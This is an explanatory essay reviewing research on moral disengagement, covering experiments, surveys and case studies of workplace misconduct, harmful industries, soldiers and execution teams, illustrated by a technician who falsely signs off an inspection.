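The 2.15 in the table means that a student with one extra point on the seven-point scale had 2.15 times the odds of saying they would send the fax. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not make the student 115 percent more likely to send it, as Moore and colleagues say. About 18 percent of the students said they would send it. Starting from that figure, one more point raises the chance to about 32 percent, which is a large difference but less than double.

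The study of employees is probably the most convincing, because a supervisor and a coworker reported each employee's misconduct. But employees passed them the survey link themselves, so someone with much to hide might have chosen a friendly colleague or not taken part. None of the studies measured misconduct at work directly, which Moore and colleagues suggest for later research.

### What the causal claim requires

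To say that a justification causes a violation through moral disengagement is to make three claims:

1. The person has the justification before acting.
2. The justification lowers the guilt they expect to feel.
3. Expecting less guilt makes them more likely to act.

A score that predicts misconduct is compatible with all three, but it could also predict misconduct if none of them were true. People who break rules for money or out of boredom may become practiced at explaining themselves.

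As Dahl and Waltzer describe moral disengagement theory, people first decide what they want to do and then delude themselves into thinking it is permissible. They see a similarity to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 argument that people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and reason about them later, when they have to justify themselves. Dahl and Waltzer disagree with this view because they think reasoning about principles is central to how people judge and act.

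However, a justification can come after the decision but before the act. The technician might decide at 5:50 that he wants the jet gone, think of the patient a minute later and sign a minute after that. The thought could not have created the wish, but it could have let him act on it. It caused the signature only if he would not have signed without a justification. Kunda's account implies that this would sometimes be true, since people draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. To test this, researchers have to give people excuses or take them away, and see whether their behavior changes.

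### Giving people an excuse, or taking it away

In *Justified Ethicality* (2011), Shaul Shalvi and colleagues gave some participants an excuse to misreport a die roll. Everyone rolled under a cup, where nobody else could see the die, and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some rolled once, and others rolled three times, although only the first roll counted. Those who rolled three times reported higher numbers, in roughly the pattern expected if they had reported the best of the three. The best of three rolls averages about 5, against 3.5 for a single roll.

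A participant who rolled a 2, then a 5, then a 3, and reported the 5 had the weak excuse of having seen a 5. This excuse was available before the participant lied, but not to those who rolled only once. Some participants may have mixed up their rolls by accident, but accidental errors would not favor the highest number.

In *Why Good People Sometimes Do Bad Things* (1999), David Bersoff arranged for participants to be overpaid and varied how easily they could justify keeping the extra money. Fewer kept it when it was harder to justify. This comes close to showing that justifications cause violations, but making an excuse harder to find may also make people more afraid of being caught or remind them of the rule.

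The results of both experiments support the claim that excuses can precede a violation and make it more likely, at least when the stakes are small. The technician could lose his career, and he has had years to collect excuses rather than a minute in a laboratory. It is therefore hard to tell from die rolls how often an excuse determines whether a technician in a hangar breaks a rule.

### Following people over time

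Another way to find out whether the excuse or the conduct came first is to ask the same people about both more than once. Moore and colleagues measured moral disengagement in one survey and, a month later, asked participants how often they had cheated, lied and stolen. Some of those acts may have happened before the first survey, so the gap doesn't establish that disengagement came first.

Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence about cause. Elizabeth Shulman and colleagues (2011) followed 1,169 young men and boys who had committed serious crimes. Those who became less ready to excuse crime also reported a faster decline in their offending, even after the researchers controlled for callousness. Roberta Fida and colleagues (2018) surveyed 866 nursing students three times, a year apart. Students who accepted more excuses one year cheated more by the next, and cheating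 more also predicted accepting more excuses a year later.

In a repeating cycle like this, the first violation may need no excuse. In *Withstanding moral disengagement*, Paciello and co-authors use the cycle to explain how misconduct at work becomes routine. Misconduct makes employees more willing to excuse it, and the excuses make it easier to repeat. They expected misconduct to lead to fewer excuses among employees who were confident that they could reflect on what they had done and learn from it. A technician with this confidence would regret his first false signature and decide never to do it again, while one without it would excuse the signature by telling himself that the fitting never leaks.

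Fida (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, writes that researchers recognize individual moral disengagement as a "key driver" of misbehavior at work, citing a meta-analysis among other studies. The yearly surveys of nursing students suggest that misbehavior also drives disengagement. Even repeated surveys cannot rule out a third cause of both. For example, a student who makes friends with cheats might start cheating and pick up their excuses in the same month.

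### Whether guilt is the link

The evidence that excuses affect behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they do so by reducing guilt. Bandura and colleagues found that pupils who accepted more excuses expected to feel less guilt (a correlation of −0.18), and that pupils who expected more guilt were less delinquent (−0.25). Both correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. If accepting excuses affected delinquency only by reducing guilt, the correlation between the two should be about 0.18 × 0.25, or 0.045. The actual correlation was 0.45, ten times as large.

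Measurement error probably explains only a little of the gap. A better defense of the theory is that the questionnaire asked about guilt in general, whereas an excuse is supposed to reduce guilt over one particular act. The technician might feel terrible about nearly any lie and still feel nothing about this one while thinking of the patient. He would then give normal answers about guilt, even though his excuse had removed his guilt over this lie.

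Moore and colleagues found a stronger link in adults. People who scored high on the scale were much less prone to guilt (−0.47), though no more or less prone to shame. People more prone to guilt were also less likely to blame a subordinate for the error, even after the researchers allowed for scores on the scale. But someone who has felt little guilt since childhood has little reason to suppress it, and might accept excuses because doing so causes no discomfort. In that case, low guilt would explain the excuses rather than the other way around.

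In a 1971 experiment, Richard Dienstbier and Pamela Munter gave students a harmless pill and told some of them that it would cause symptoms like a pounding heart. Students who expected these symptoms cheated more on a test afterwards, apparently because they could attribute their nervousness to the pill. This suggests that discomfort before an act restrains people if they connect it with the act. The experiment is old and did not test justifications.

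To test the whole chain, researchers would have to give an excuse to a random half of the participants, measure how much guilt each person expected to feel, and then see who cheated. But asking participants how guilty they would feel about cheating, just before they have a chance to cheat, may remind them of the standard that the excuse was helping them forget.

### Justifying the act afterwards

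People also justify an act after committing it, when the justification can't have caused it. In *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018) studied how people respond to learning what their conduct led to. Students read a story in which they were in bed before an important exam when a drunk friend, Pat, phoned to ask for a ride home. In one version, they got up and took Pat home. In the others, they told Pat to drive slowly, went back to sleep, and then learned that the police had arrested Pat for drunk driving, that Pat had hit a telephone pole, or that Pat had hit a minivan and a baby would probably die.

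The researchers removed nine students who said they would never have let Pat drive, which left 182. The students who stayed in bed in the story reported more guilt and shame than those who helped. Guilt and shame rose slightly once students learned the consequences, but a dying baby did not raise them reliably more than an arrest did. The students then rated things they might tell Pat, such as that circumstances beyond their control had prevented them from coming.

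Students who felt more shame favored these excuses more, and students who felt more guilt favored them less. Tillman and colleagues had expected both feelings to lead to more excuses. They suggest that shame makes people protect their reputation, while guilt makes them accept fault and want to put things right. The result for guilt also fits Bandura's theory that excuses keep guilt down. Because the researchers measured the students' excuses and feelings only once after each part of the story, either could have influenced the other.

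The story had the students abandon Pat and gave the exam as a reason, so they did not make that choice themselves. When the researchers asked why they had let Pat drive, the most common kind of answer was something like needing rest for the exam. The researchers counted such answers as moral disengagement, but many of the students may just have been repeating the story. The excuses were also meant for Pat, so a student might have used one to save the friendship without believing it.

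Lisa Shu, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported in 2011 that people who cheated in experiments became more willing to excuse dishonesty afterwards and remembered moral rules less well. Journals retracted other papers by Gino but not this one. It still deserves the same caution as her other findings until independent researchers confirm it. With that reservation, it is better evidence than the story about Pat that people justify violations after committing them, because the participants themselves cheated.

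A justification that someone thinks of only after one violation may help cause the next. If the technician thinks of the patient only on the drive home, the thought did not cause that signature. But the next time an air ambulance is waiting, he already has the justification and may sign sooner.

### Trait, process or excuse

Researchers disagree about what moral disengagement is. Moore and colleagues treat it as a trait that makes some people readier than others to accept excuses, whatever the situation. Paciello and co-authors treat it as a process that temporarily bypasses a person's self-regulation. On that view, the technician's judgment of this one signature shifts from "It was wrong of me to sign" toward "It wasn't wrong" or "It wasn't really my doing". A third possibility, close to Haidt's view of moral reasoning, is that most of what researchers measure is excuses people make up after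 the event.

Bandura sides with the process view. In 2018 he argued that moral disengagement is not a character trait and that a single all-purpose questionnaire cannot measure it. But his own 1996 paper measured "proneness" to disengagement and compared "high moral disengagers" with others, so he helped create the confusion.

Whether disengagement is a process or a trait affects how researchers should design their studies. If it is a process, the twenty-minute slot leads the technician to an excuse, and the excuse leads him to sign, so researchers should look for the excuse between the pressure and the violation. If it is a trait, he had it before anybody planned the slot, and it determines how strongly the pressure affects him compared with a colleague. Studies often describe the process but measure the trait once with a questionnaire, which cannot show that a person changed. But if researchers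 choose at random whom to put under pressure, and those people accept more excuses on the same questionnaire than the rest, the pressure has changed their answers.

The two views also lead to different practical advice. Employers who believe in the trait may want to screen applicants, and Moore and colleagues suggest trying the scale on applicants without showing the results to the people hiring. On the process view, screening is not enough, because even decent technicians in a hangar will sign falsely if every slot is twenty minutes long.

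Moore and colleagues can defend the trait view by pointing out that their score predicted conduct in several settings. They also allow that a situation can trigger disengagement and that a person's readiness for it can change over the years. A defender of the process view can reply that differences between people do not explain why the same technician is honest on Monday and dishonest on Tuesday, which Bandura set out to explain.

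Moore and colleagues also suggest that high scorers may be the people with the most developed ways of rationalizing decisions they have made by intuition, which would support the third view. If so, some of them may break rules for reasons other than the ones they give and just be good at explaining it. That would account for much of the correlation between scores and misconduct, but not for the experiments in which an excuse changed what people did.

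Moral disengagement is probably both a trait and a process. People seem to differ in how easily they accept excuses, and a particular excuse can also change what someone does on a given occasion. There is much more evidence for the trait, mainly because questionnaires are cheaper than experiments.

### What agreement with an excuse leaves open

Someone who agrees with an excuse on a questionnaire has not necessarily ever used it. They may agree because their standards differ from the researchers'. One of the statements for children is "It is alright to lie to keep your friends out of trouble." A child who believes this has no standard against such lies to switch off. That child is not disengaging by Bandura's definition, yet the answer raises their moral disengagement score.

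Some statements are also close to being questions about the misconduct they are supposed to predict. One statement on euphemistic labeling says it is not a bad thing to "get high" once in a while, and another plays down taking things from a store without paying. The delinquency checklist covers both drug use and theft. Children who see nothing wrong with drugs or shoplifting will probably score high on both the statements and the checklist, so the correlation will partly reflect their values rather than how they justify violating them.

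The opposite error matters more for the technician. He believes that people should not sign for work they have not done, and he would say so on a questionnaire or to a trainee. He might reject all eight statements on the adult questionnaire, get the lowest possible score, and still sign that evening with a patient on board and the supervisor waiting. A questionnaire about excuses in general is likely to miss a man who makes one exception, though he is the kind of person the theory was meant to explain.

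## Evidence from companies and other workplaces

Many researchers have asked employees about their jobs, bosses and misconduct. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) combined the results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*. Pooling studies in a meta-analysis tends to cancel out chance errors in the small ones.

Employees disengaged less if they were honest and modest, conscientious, empathetic or prone to guilt, and more if they thought that right and wrong depend on circumstances. Those who disengaged more committed more misconduct, helped colleagues less, did their own work less well and were more inclined to quit. The link with misconduct remained after the researchers controlled for narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and entitlement, so disengagement is distinct from these traits.

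Disengagement was also much more common under abusive supervisors and where employees thought people got ahead through office politics. It was only somewhat less common under ethical leaders and where employees were treated fairly. If these associations reflect causes, a company would reduce disengagement more by removing an abusive supervisor than by replacing an ordinary supervisor with a highly ethical one.

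### Guilt before and after the act

Among the pupils near Rome, guilt seemed to explain little of the link between excuses and delinquency. The workplace results fit Bandura's theory better. Disengaged employees were less likely to notice that a choice was a moral one, judged misconduct less harshly and expected to feel less guilty about it. These differences helped explain their misconduct, though correlations alone cannot show which came first.

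After misconduct, however, morally disengaged employees reported more guilt and shame than others did. They may have had more misconduct to feel guilty about. For example, a technician who accepts excuses easily might skip ten inspections a year and feel 3 points of guilt over each, while a stricter colleague skips one and feels 10 points. The technician's guilt would total 30 points and his colleague's 10, even though excuses had removed most of his guilt over each skipped inspection.

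Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?* that guilt was lower only when people also disengaged after the misconduct. A technician who uses an excuse to sign off on something he shouldn't may therefore feel guilty later unless he justifies it to himself again.

Much of this research relies on employees' reports about themselves, which can make excuses and misconduct look more closely linked than they are. The same may have happened with the pupils near Rome. Averaging the surveys in a meta-analysis doesn't remove an error they all share.

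### Documents from four harmful industries

In 2009, Jenny White, Bandura and Lisa Bero studied companies' internal documents and public statements about research instead of using questionnaires. The documents came from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silica industries. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, can cause a rare liver cancer, and silica dust scars the lungs. A company that learns its product is harmful has to decide what to do with the finding, so its statements about research are a sensible place to look for excuses.

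White and her co-authors then coded the material by matching what it said to the mechanisms of moral disengagement. Each industry had used all but one of the mechanisms. The examples below illustrate the mechanisms, but they come from the wider historical record of these industries rather than from the coding.

| Mechanism | Industry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Vinyl chloride | In 1974 producers warned that a strict exposure limit would destroy more than a million jobs. |
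| Euphemistic labeling | Silica | Companies that opposed a ban on sand for abrasive blasting formed the "Silica Safety Association". |
| Advantageous comparison | Tobacco | At a congressional hearing in 1994, an executive likened the risks of cigarettes to those of snack cakes. |
| Displacement of responsibility | Tobacco | Cigarette makers argued in court that the warnings Congress required on packs shielded them from liability. |
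| Diffusion of responsibility | Vinyl chloride | American producers agreed through their trade association to keep European findings of cancer in rats confidential. |
| Distortion of consequences | Tobacco | A 1969 company memo declared, "Doubt is our product." |
| Attribution of blame | Lead | An official of the lead industry's association blamed childhood lead poisoning on "ineducable" parents. |

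Testimony by 14 senior tobacco executives shows how companies can use blame as a legal defense. The executives said their companies provided information and smokers chose to smoke, which left smokers with full moral responsibility for the harm. But the industry had spent years disputing that information.

The coding shows that Bandura's mechanisms fit what these companies wrote, but not that the companies disengaged more than others. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz supplied the original documents on lead, vinyl chloride and silica. Historians are likely to collect such documents because they reveal concealment, and many became public only through lawsuits. To judge how much the result means, researchers would also have to code documents from harmless industries, since a bakery that advertises how many families it feeds is also claiming a worthy purpose.

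#### What the documents reveal about their writers

Bandura's theory is about what people tell themselves, whereas a public statement is meant for others. In a 1954 newspaper advertisement, American cigarette makers called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". We can't tell from the wording whether the writer believed this, wrote it to calm doubts, or knew it was false and felt nothing.

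Internal documents seem more promising because their writers had less reason to make themselves look good. But the memo about doubt is too frank to be good evidence of disengagement. Its author planned to distort the consequences for the public and apparently felt no need to distort them for himself. In a 1957 report, British American Tobacco's scientists wrote "zephyr" instead of "cancer". The code word could have kept an outsider from understanding the report, but it would hardly have comforted anyone who knew what it meant.

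Companies also have legal reasons to teach euphemisms. In a 2008 presentation, General Motors told employees to avoid words like "defect" and "problem" in writing and suggested "does not perform to design" and "issue" instead. The American road safety regulator published the list in 2014, after GM admitted that it had been slow to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. An engineer who wrote "issue" may have been following company advice about lawsuits, so the word is weak evidence of moral disengagement.

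Comparing people's private and public writing helps show whether they relied on their own excuses. If managers were blunt with each other and mild with customers, they were probably deceiving the customers. If a manager gives his public excuse to a colleague who already knows the facts, he is more likely to rely on it himself, though he may also want the colleague to think well of him. Notes written before a decision are better evidence than statements written after a scandal.

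A statement can also matter whether or not its writer believed it. A cigarette factory worker who reads that the science is unsettled has an excuse to keep working there, even if the public relations office made up that claim.

### Broken procedures and unreported accidents

Research on workplace safety comes closest to the technician's case, because a worker who leaves off his ear protection or skips a step before repairing a machine is not attacking anyone. Probst, Petitta and colleagues (2018), in *Safety-Related Moral Disengagement in Response to Job Insecurity*, give examples of excuses such workers might use: people exaggerate the risks, safety is the job of the supervisor or some designated official, nobody else follows the rules, or accidents happen only to inattentive people.

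Workers can also break a rule by failing to report an accident. Like the false signature, this corrupts a record that other people rely on. If three people slip on the same step and none of them reports it, the safety office has no reason to repair the step.

In a 2017 paper, Laura Petitta, Tahira Probst and Claudio Barbaranelli analyzed a survey of 1,033 employees in 28 Italian organizations. Employees who accepted more excuses about safety left more accidents unreported, though the estimated effect was modest, at 0.24. Most of the employees had no accidents to report, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the roughly 160 who did. The effect was nearly the same, at 0.22. Moral disengagement accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in reporting within this smaller group.

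Disengagement also varied with the organization's safety culture. It was lower where the culture was bureaucratic (roughly, run on written rules) and higher where it was technocratic (roughly, run on expertise and results). Perhaps it is harder to argue that a written rule does not apply in a particular case. Culture appeared to affect accident reporting only through disengagement. But the researchers used a convenience sample and asked about everything in the same survey, so employees who already hid accidents may have described their organizations in ways that fit that behavior.

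Supervisors seem to matter more for accident reporting than the wider organization does. *Organizational safety climate* reports a survey of 1,238 employees in 33 organizations in which supervisors' enforcement of safety predicted the number of unreported accidents more consistently than the organization's overall safety climate did.

### Fear of losing the job

A worker may hide an injury, without making any excuse for it, because he fears that reporting it would put him first on the list at the next layoff. Probst and colleagues surveyed 389 working adults in the United States twice to find out whether job insecurity also makes people morally disengage. Those who felt less secure in their jobs later accepted more excuses about safety, and people who accepted more excuses followed safety procedures less and did less to help coworkers with safety.

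The researchers explain this as a response to a broken bargain. Employees often feel they have an unwritten agreement to work hard in exchange for a secure job. When the job seems insecure, they think the employer has broken the agreement, so cutting corners seems fair. This is mainly moral justification, with some blaming of the employer.

The effect was stronger among employees who felt well supported by their organization and supervisor. Probst and colleagues had considered that support might either help people cope with the threat or make it feel like a worse betrayal, and the results fit the second possibility. The difference may also arise because well-supported employees start out with few excuses and so have more room to acquire them, while colleagues who already distrust the company cannot become much more cynical.

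*Job insecurity can be bad for business, ASU research finds* (ASU News, 2016) reports that job insecurity led to more moral disengagement among workers who thought they had more and better options elsewhere. If fear of losing a job were the only cause, the effect should be weaker among these workers, because they have less to lose. Ned Wellman, one of the researchers, says that insecure workers are more likely to think that the people they harm deserve it for violating their agreement.

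In *Job Insecurity in the COVID-19 Pandemic on Counterproductive Work Behavior of Millennials*, Yiwen and Hahn (2021) also found that moral disengagement linked job insecurity to harmful conduct at work. They surveyed employees of eight Chinese technology companies three times over six weeks. Of the 553 valid responses to the first survey, 298 remained in the final sample, and the people who dropped out may have been the most insecure or the least cooperative.

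All of these surveys measured how insecure people felt, and resenting an employer may itself make someone feel insecure. An earlier experiment by Probst avoids this problem because she chose which participants to threaten with layoffs. Those she threatened committed more safety violations. The experiment shows that the threat itself can lead to violations, but the evidence on whether excuses connect the threat to the violations still comes from the surveys.

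### Targets and divided work

A technician given twenty minutes for a job that takes forty can meet that target only by skipping the inspection or lying about it. Targets encourage violations most when the organization checks the number and not the work behind it. A factory that pays a bonus for a hundred days without an accident also gives its workers a reason not to report one. For similar reasons, US Army officers have reported that compulsory training had been completed when it never took place.

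The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch staff to sell each customer as many as eight products. In 2016 regulators fined it $185 million because employees had opened about two million accounts that customers might not have authorized. People inside the bank called such practices "gaming". The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years, and its chief executive said there had been no incentive to do bad things. Executives could blame the employees, who could in turn blame the sales targets.

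Employees who hide a product's faults from customers, or break other rules to benefit their employer, may do so out of loyalty or under pressure. *A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* (2026) covers 410 studies with 140,808 participants and finds evidence of both. Employees who felt drawn to the organization broke rules for it largely because they identified with it. When the organization put employees under stress, moral disengagement linked the stress to the misconduct. A technician who is loyal to the company and one who fears a supervisor might therefore sign the same false entry for different reasons, and only the second may need much of an excuse. But loyalty can also serve as an excuse, so the two routes probably overlap more than they appear to in the statistics.

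Pressure can also come from a boss's personality. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why does a leader's other-oriented perfectionism lead employees to do bad things?*, argue that leaders who demand perfection from others give employees an excuse and encouragement to break rules to benefit the company. They tested this on 266 full-time employees at two points in time.

Dividing work makes it easier for everyone to disown the result. A lawyer whom General Motors hired to investigate its faulty ignition switches reported that employees had a gesture for this, the "GM salute", in which they crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the problem was someone else's. Engineers, lawyers and committees had each handled part of the ignition switch problem for years while people died in the cars.

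Fida thinks that research on individuals misses something when members of an organization commit misconduct together to serve its goals. One of her examples is Facebook, which agreed in 2022 to pay $90 million to settle a lawsuit over tracking users after they had logged out. Another is the opioid epidemic in the United States, which led to settlements of $26 billion. If she is right, a survey that adds up each employee's excuses could miss an excuse that is part of how the company works, like the euphemism a new technician picks up in his first week.

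### Leaders' example and the ethical climate

People learn what an organization tolerates partly by watching those in charge. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* combines 12 studies with 6,892 participants and finds that employees of exploitative, authoritarian or abusive leaders were moderately more likely to break rules on the company's behalf. *The Impact of Exploitative Leadership and Moral Disengagement* reports that nurses with exploitative supervisors showed more moral disengagement and withdrew more from their work. Bad leaders could encourage misconduct by setting an example, demanding it or giving people a grievance, and surveys like these do not distinguish between the three.

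An ethical climate is employees' shared sense of how their organization handles moral questions. *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees' Behavior* (Pagliaro, Lo Presti and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of climate in a survey of 376 workers at eleven small and medium-sized Italian companies. The two were a climate of self-interest, in which people are mostly out for themselves, and a climate of friendship, in which they look out for each other.

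Workers who saw more self-interest around them morally disengaged more (an effect of 0.21), and those who disengaged more reported more harmful conduct, such as stealing from the employer (0.41). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.09. A self-interested climate also made people identify less with the company, which added about 0.04. The total indirect effect was therefore 0.13, and roughly two thirds of it came through moral disengagement. That effect is still small in absolute terms, and the climates explained only 6 percent of the differences in moral disengagement between workers.

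A friendly climate had no reliable link with disengagement, perhaps because workers who look after each other also cover for each other. The workers answered all the questions at once, so their reports of a self-interested climate could also be partly an excuse. Someone who steals from his employer has a reason to describe his colleagues as selfish, because it makes him look better by comparison.

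#### When an ethical leader does not help

Feng and Chen (2026), in *The paradox of moral salience*, report a result that seems to count against ethical leadership. They surveyed employees of a large construction company in central China three times, a month apart, and had complete answers from 252. Employees first rated how rude their coworkers were and how ethical their supervisor was. They answered questions on moral disengagement in the second survey, and in the third they reported how often they cheated at work, for instance by pretending to be busy.

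Employees with ruder coworkers disengaged more, and those who disengaged more cheated more. The link between rudeness and disengagement was stronger among employees who rated their supervisor as highly ethical. For them, each extra point of rudeness on a five-point scale was associated with 0.36 points more disengagement, compared with 0.03 for employees who rated their supervisor lower. Feng and Chen think that when a leader preaches respect but rudeness continues, employees conclude that the rules are empty talk and blame the leader for not enforcing them.

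The study's coefficients also imply that, among employees with unusually polite coworkers, those with the more ethical supervisor scored nearly 0.4 points lower on disengagement than those with the less ethical one. Among employees with unusually rude coworkers, those with the more ethical supervisor scored about 0.1 points higher, which is probably too little to matter. So ethical leadership seems to have lost its benefit among rude coworkers rather than done harm. Employees rated their supervisors 4.2 out of 5 on average, and even the "less ethical" ones scored about 3.7, so the study provides little evidence about bad leaders.

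The measure of disengagement is another weakness. One of its four statements is that questionable behavior is sometimes justifiable given the interpersonal atmosphere in the organization. Employees with rude coworkers have more reason to agree with that, even if they would never use it as an excuse. The effect on cheating was also small. Under the more ethical supervisors, each extra point of rudeness was associated with 0.07 points more cheating through disengagement. Feng and Chen acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes and that the result may not hold outside China.

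*How leaders restrict employees' deviance* reports more favorable results. Employees disengaged less when their leaders treated them fairly in person, and disengagement led to less misconduct under ethical leaders than under others. This need not contradict Feng and Chen, who studied an earlier step, how employees come to disengage. An ethical supervisor could give the technician one more excuse, because the supervisor's talk about ethics changes nothing in the hangar, and still make it harder for him to act on his excuses.

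### Attempts to reduce disengagement at work

Most advice in this field is based on correlations. Feng and Chen, for example, recommend that managers enforce the standards they preach and train employees to recognize common excuses, but did not test either measure. Such training might mainly help people recognize others' excuses rather than their own.

In 2019, Celia Moore and others reported four laboratory and field studies from the United States and China. Ethical leadership made people less likely to morally disengage and reduced unethical decisions and conduct. In two of the studies, the effect was strongest among people who cared little about being moral, but in another it was strongest among people who cared a lot. A company therefore cannot tell from these results whether an ethical leader will influence the employees it worries about.

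Reminding people of the harm may also help. Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues found in 2014 that such reminders made people less likely to disengage when they stood to gain a moderate amount. When the gain was large, conscientiousness reduced disengagement instead. For the technician, the reminder could be a line on the work card about what happens when that fitting leaks in flight. This would counter his main excuse, that nothing will come of it, but would work less well if he expects to lose his job.

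Danielle Warren and colleagues followed a bank that introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less misconduct and were more inclined to behave ethically. That is a surprisingly lasting improvement for one session, and something else at the bank may have changed. The results also concern the bank's general culture, so they do not show that employees made fewer excuses.

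A company might also help people resist their own excuses. *Withstanding moral disengagement* reports surveys of 359 people in the United Kingdom and 1,308 in Italy. Disengagement led less strongly to later misconduct among people who were confident they could act on their standards. But the surveys did not assign this confidence, and people who have often resisted temptation have good reason to feel it, so training that only raised employees' confidence might not have the same effect.

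Employers can also change the conditions that make the excuse attractive. If the operator planned forty minutes for a job that takes forty, the technician would not need an excuse to skip it. Safety climate may have a similar effect. Bazzoli and Probst (2022), in *COVID-19 moral disengagement and prevention behaviors*, found that workers who thought their workplace took the virus seriously were less likely to justify ignoring precautions and more likely to follow them, both at work and elsewhere.

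Employers and regulators can also make honesty less risky. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, where pilots, mechanics and others can report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an inadvertent violation. People have sent in well over a million reports, though this does not show how many violations the system has prevented. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, so it would not protect the technician if he confessed to the false signature. But he could use the system to report that the schedule allows twenty minutes for an inspection that takes forty.

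## Evidence from armed forces and execution teams

Moral disengagement is harder to recognize in soldiers and execution teams than in the hangar technician, who broke a rule. A soldier who shoots a man may not have broken any, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters, and a prison officer at an execution is carrying out a court's sentence.

Researchers have surveyed the public about its support for force, studied people who use force, and talked to US Army officers about false paperwork. Findings about one group may not hold for the others, because a person can support an air strike without hurting anyone or breaking a rule, and an officer can invent a training record without ever having used force.

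### Why lawful killing is a hard case

An article in Military Review (2015) describes a young soldier driving supplies to scattered units. His commander orders him not to stop for anything, even children blocking the road, because the enemy uses children to halt convoys. If he kills a child, he can say that he had orders and that his comrades would have died if he had stopped. In Bandura's terms, he would be displacing responsibility and claiming a worthy purpose. But both statements could be true, and a conscientious commander would have to consider the danger to the convoy.

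The laws of war forbid soldiers to aim at civilians. They tolerate harm to civilians as a side effect of attacking a military target if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. Soldiers must also refuse plainly criminal orders. Lawyers could argue about whether the driver's order meets these conditions. Someone making an excuse can use the law's words while ignoring its conditions.

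| What the soldier says | Sound if | An excuse if |
|---|---|---|
| "He was an enemy fighter." | The man was taking part in the fighting and had not surrendered. | The man was a prisoner, or the soldier decided this after shooting him. |
| "It was collateral damage." | The target was military, and the attackers weighed the harm to civilians and tried to limit it. | Nobody thought about the civilians beforehand. |
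| "I had orders." | The order was lawful, or the soldier had no reason to doubt it. | The order was plainly criminal. |
| "It was necessary." | The act served a military purpose and the law permits it. | The law forbids the act even when it would help, as with torture. |

A person can have a good reason for an action that turns out to be a terrible mistake. In *Ethics in Complex Contingencies*, Pfaff describes soldiers who were searching for insurgents. They knocked on an apartment door, identified themselves in English and Arabic, and heard a shot from inside. They broke down the door and threw in a grenade, which killed a teenage girl and her father. The father had fired because he mistook the soldiers for criminals. The patrol leader had little time and a real reason to think that someone was shooting at his men. A researcher who looked only at the outcome and the leader's claim of self-defense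 could easily conclude that he was making an excuse, when he was explaining an error.

Bandura acknowledges that philosophers devised principles of just war to specify when force is justified, but he warns that people are so good at justifying violence that they can present almost any cruelty as moral. He is probably right, but a soldier who sincerely believes that killing enemy fighters is permissible has no self-censure to suppress. If he kills a prisoner, he breaks a rule that he probably accepts. Acts that soldiers' own rules forbid are therefore better evidence of moral disengagement than killing in general.

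### Public support for military force

Alfred McAlister, Bandura and Steven Owen were surveying people across the United States about military force, using randomly dialed phone numbers, when the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened. They reported in 2006 that moral disengagement about the use of force was higher among people who answered after the attacks than among those who answered before.

People who disengaged more gave stronger support to immediate strikes on suspected terrorist bases abroad and to bombing Iraq. In the statistical analysis, the rise in disengagement accounted for the whole effect of the attacks on support for force. Disengagement also accounted for all the differences between social groups in support for striking terrorist bases, and for some of the differences in support for bombing Iraq.

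Respondents did not choose whether the researchers called them before or after the attacks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that events can change how readily people accept justifications for violence, and that disengagement is not purely a fixed trait. The evidence that disengagement leads to support for particular strikes is weaker, because it is a correlation between answers in the same interview.

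The attacks also changed the facts. Someone who opposed military action in August and favored it in October may have believed throughout that a country may use force to defend itself. Their change of mind would then come from applying the same standard to new facts, not from moral disengagement.

Some of the answers are harder to explain this way. The researchers also measured whether people played down civilian casualties and saw enemies as less than human. The attacks did not change how many civilians an air strike kills, so greater readiness to play down those deaths would be a clearer sign of disengagement. Bombing Iraq is also harder to justify as self-defense, since Iraq had not carried out the attacks, though some respondents may have believed it had.

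Few other researchers have worked on this question. *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* (2019) reviewed twelve articles on it, and McAlister had written or co-written seven of them.

### Execution teams

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams who comfort the families of the victim and of the condemned inmate, and guards who take no part in executions. They assessed each group on all eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. The executioners offered the most moral, social and economic justifications, disowned responsibility the most, and were the most inclined to dehumanize the inmates. The support teams rejected such views, and the uninvolved guards did too, but less firmly.

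Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes how an execution team divides its work. One member straps down the left leg, another the right leg, a third the left arm and torso, a fourth the right arm and torso, and a fifth the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California who had strapped down offenders' legs in 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner." Another guard said the decision belonged to judges and juries and he was only there to do the job. Some guards avoided getting to know the inmates because knowing them made the job harder.

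The guards are right that juries impose the sentence, but jurors also tend not to feel responsible for it, according to research by the psychologist Craig Haney that Bandura cites. They believe their instructions require the sentence, expect appeal judges to make the real decision, or doubt that the execution will ever happen. Everyone in this chain can therefore attribute the decision to someone else.

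One executioner's remark is better evidence of disengagement than any of these justifications. His first execution upset him, but the next two or three did not, and that troubled him: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." He evidently still thought killing someone ought to upset him. Those who said only that the law justified the execution may simply have believed it.

Guards who believe in the death penalty are probably more willing to join an execution team, so the differences between the groups could have existed before the team members took the job. One team member said he would stop if he felt the work was against his morals and the Bible. Bandura interprets this as a moral justification that spares him distress, but the man could equally have thought about the death penalty and concluded that it is just.

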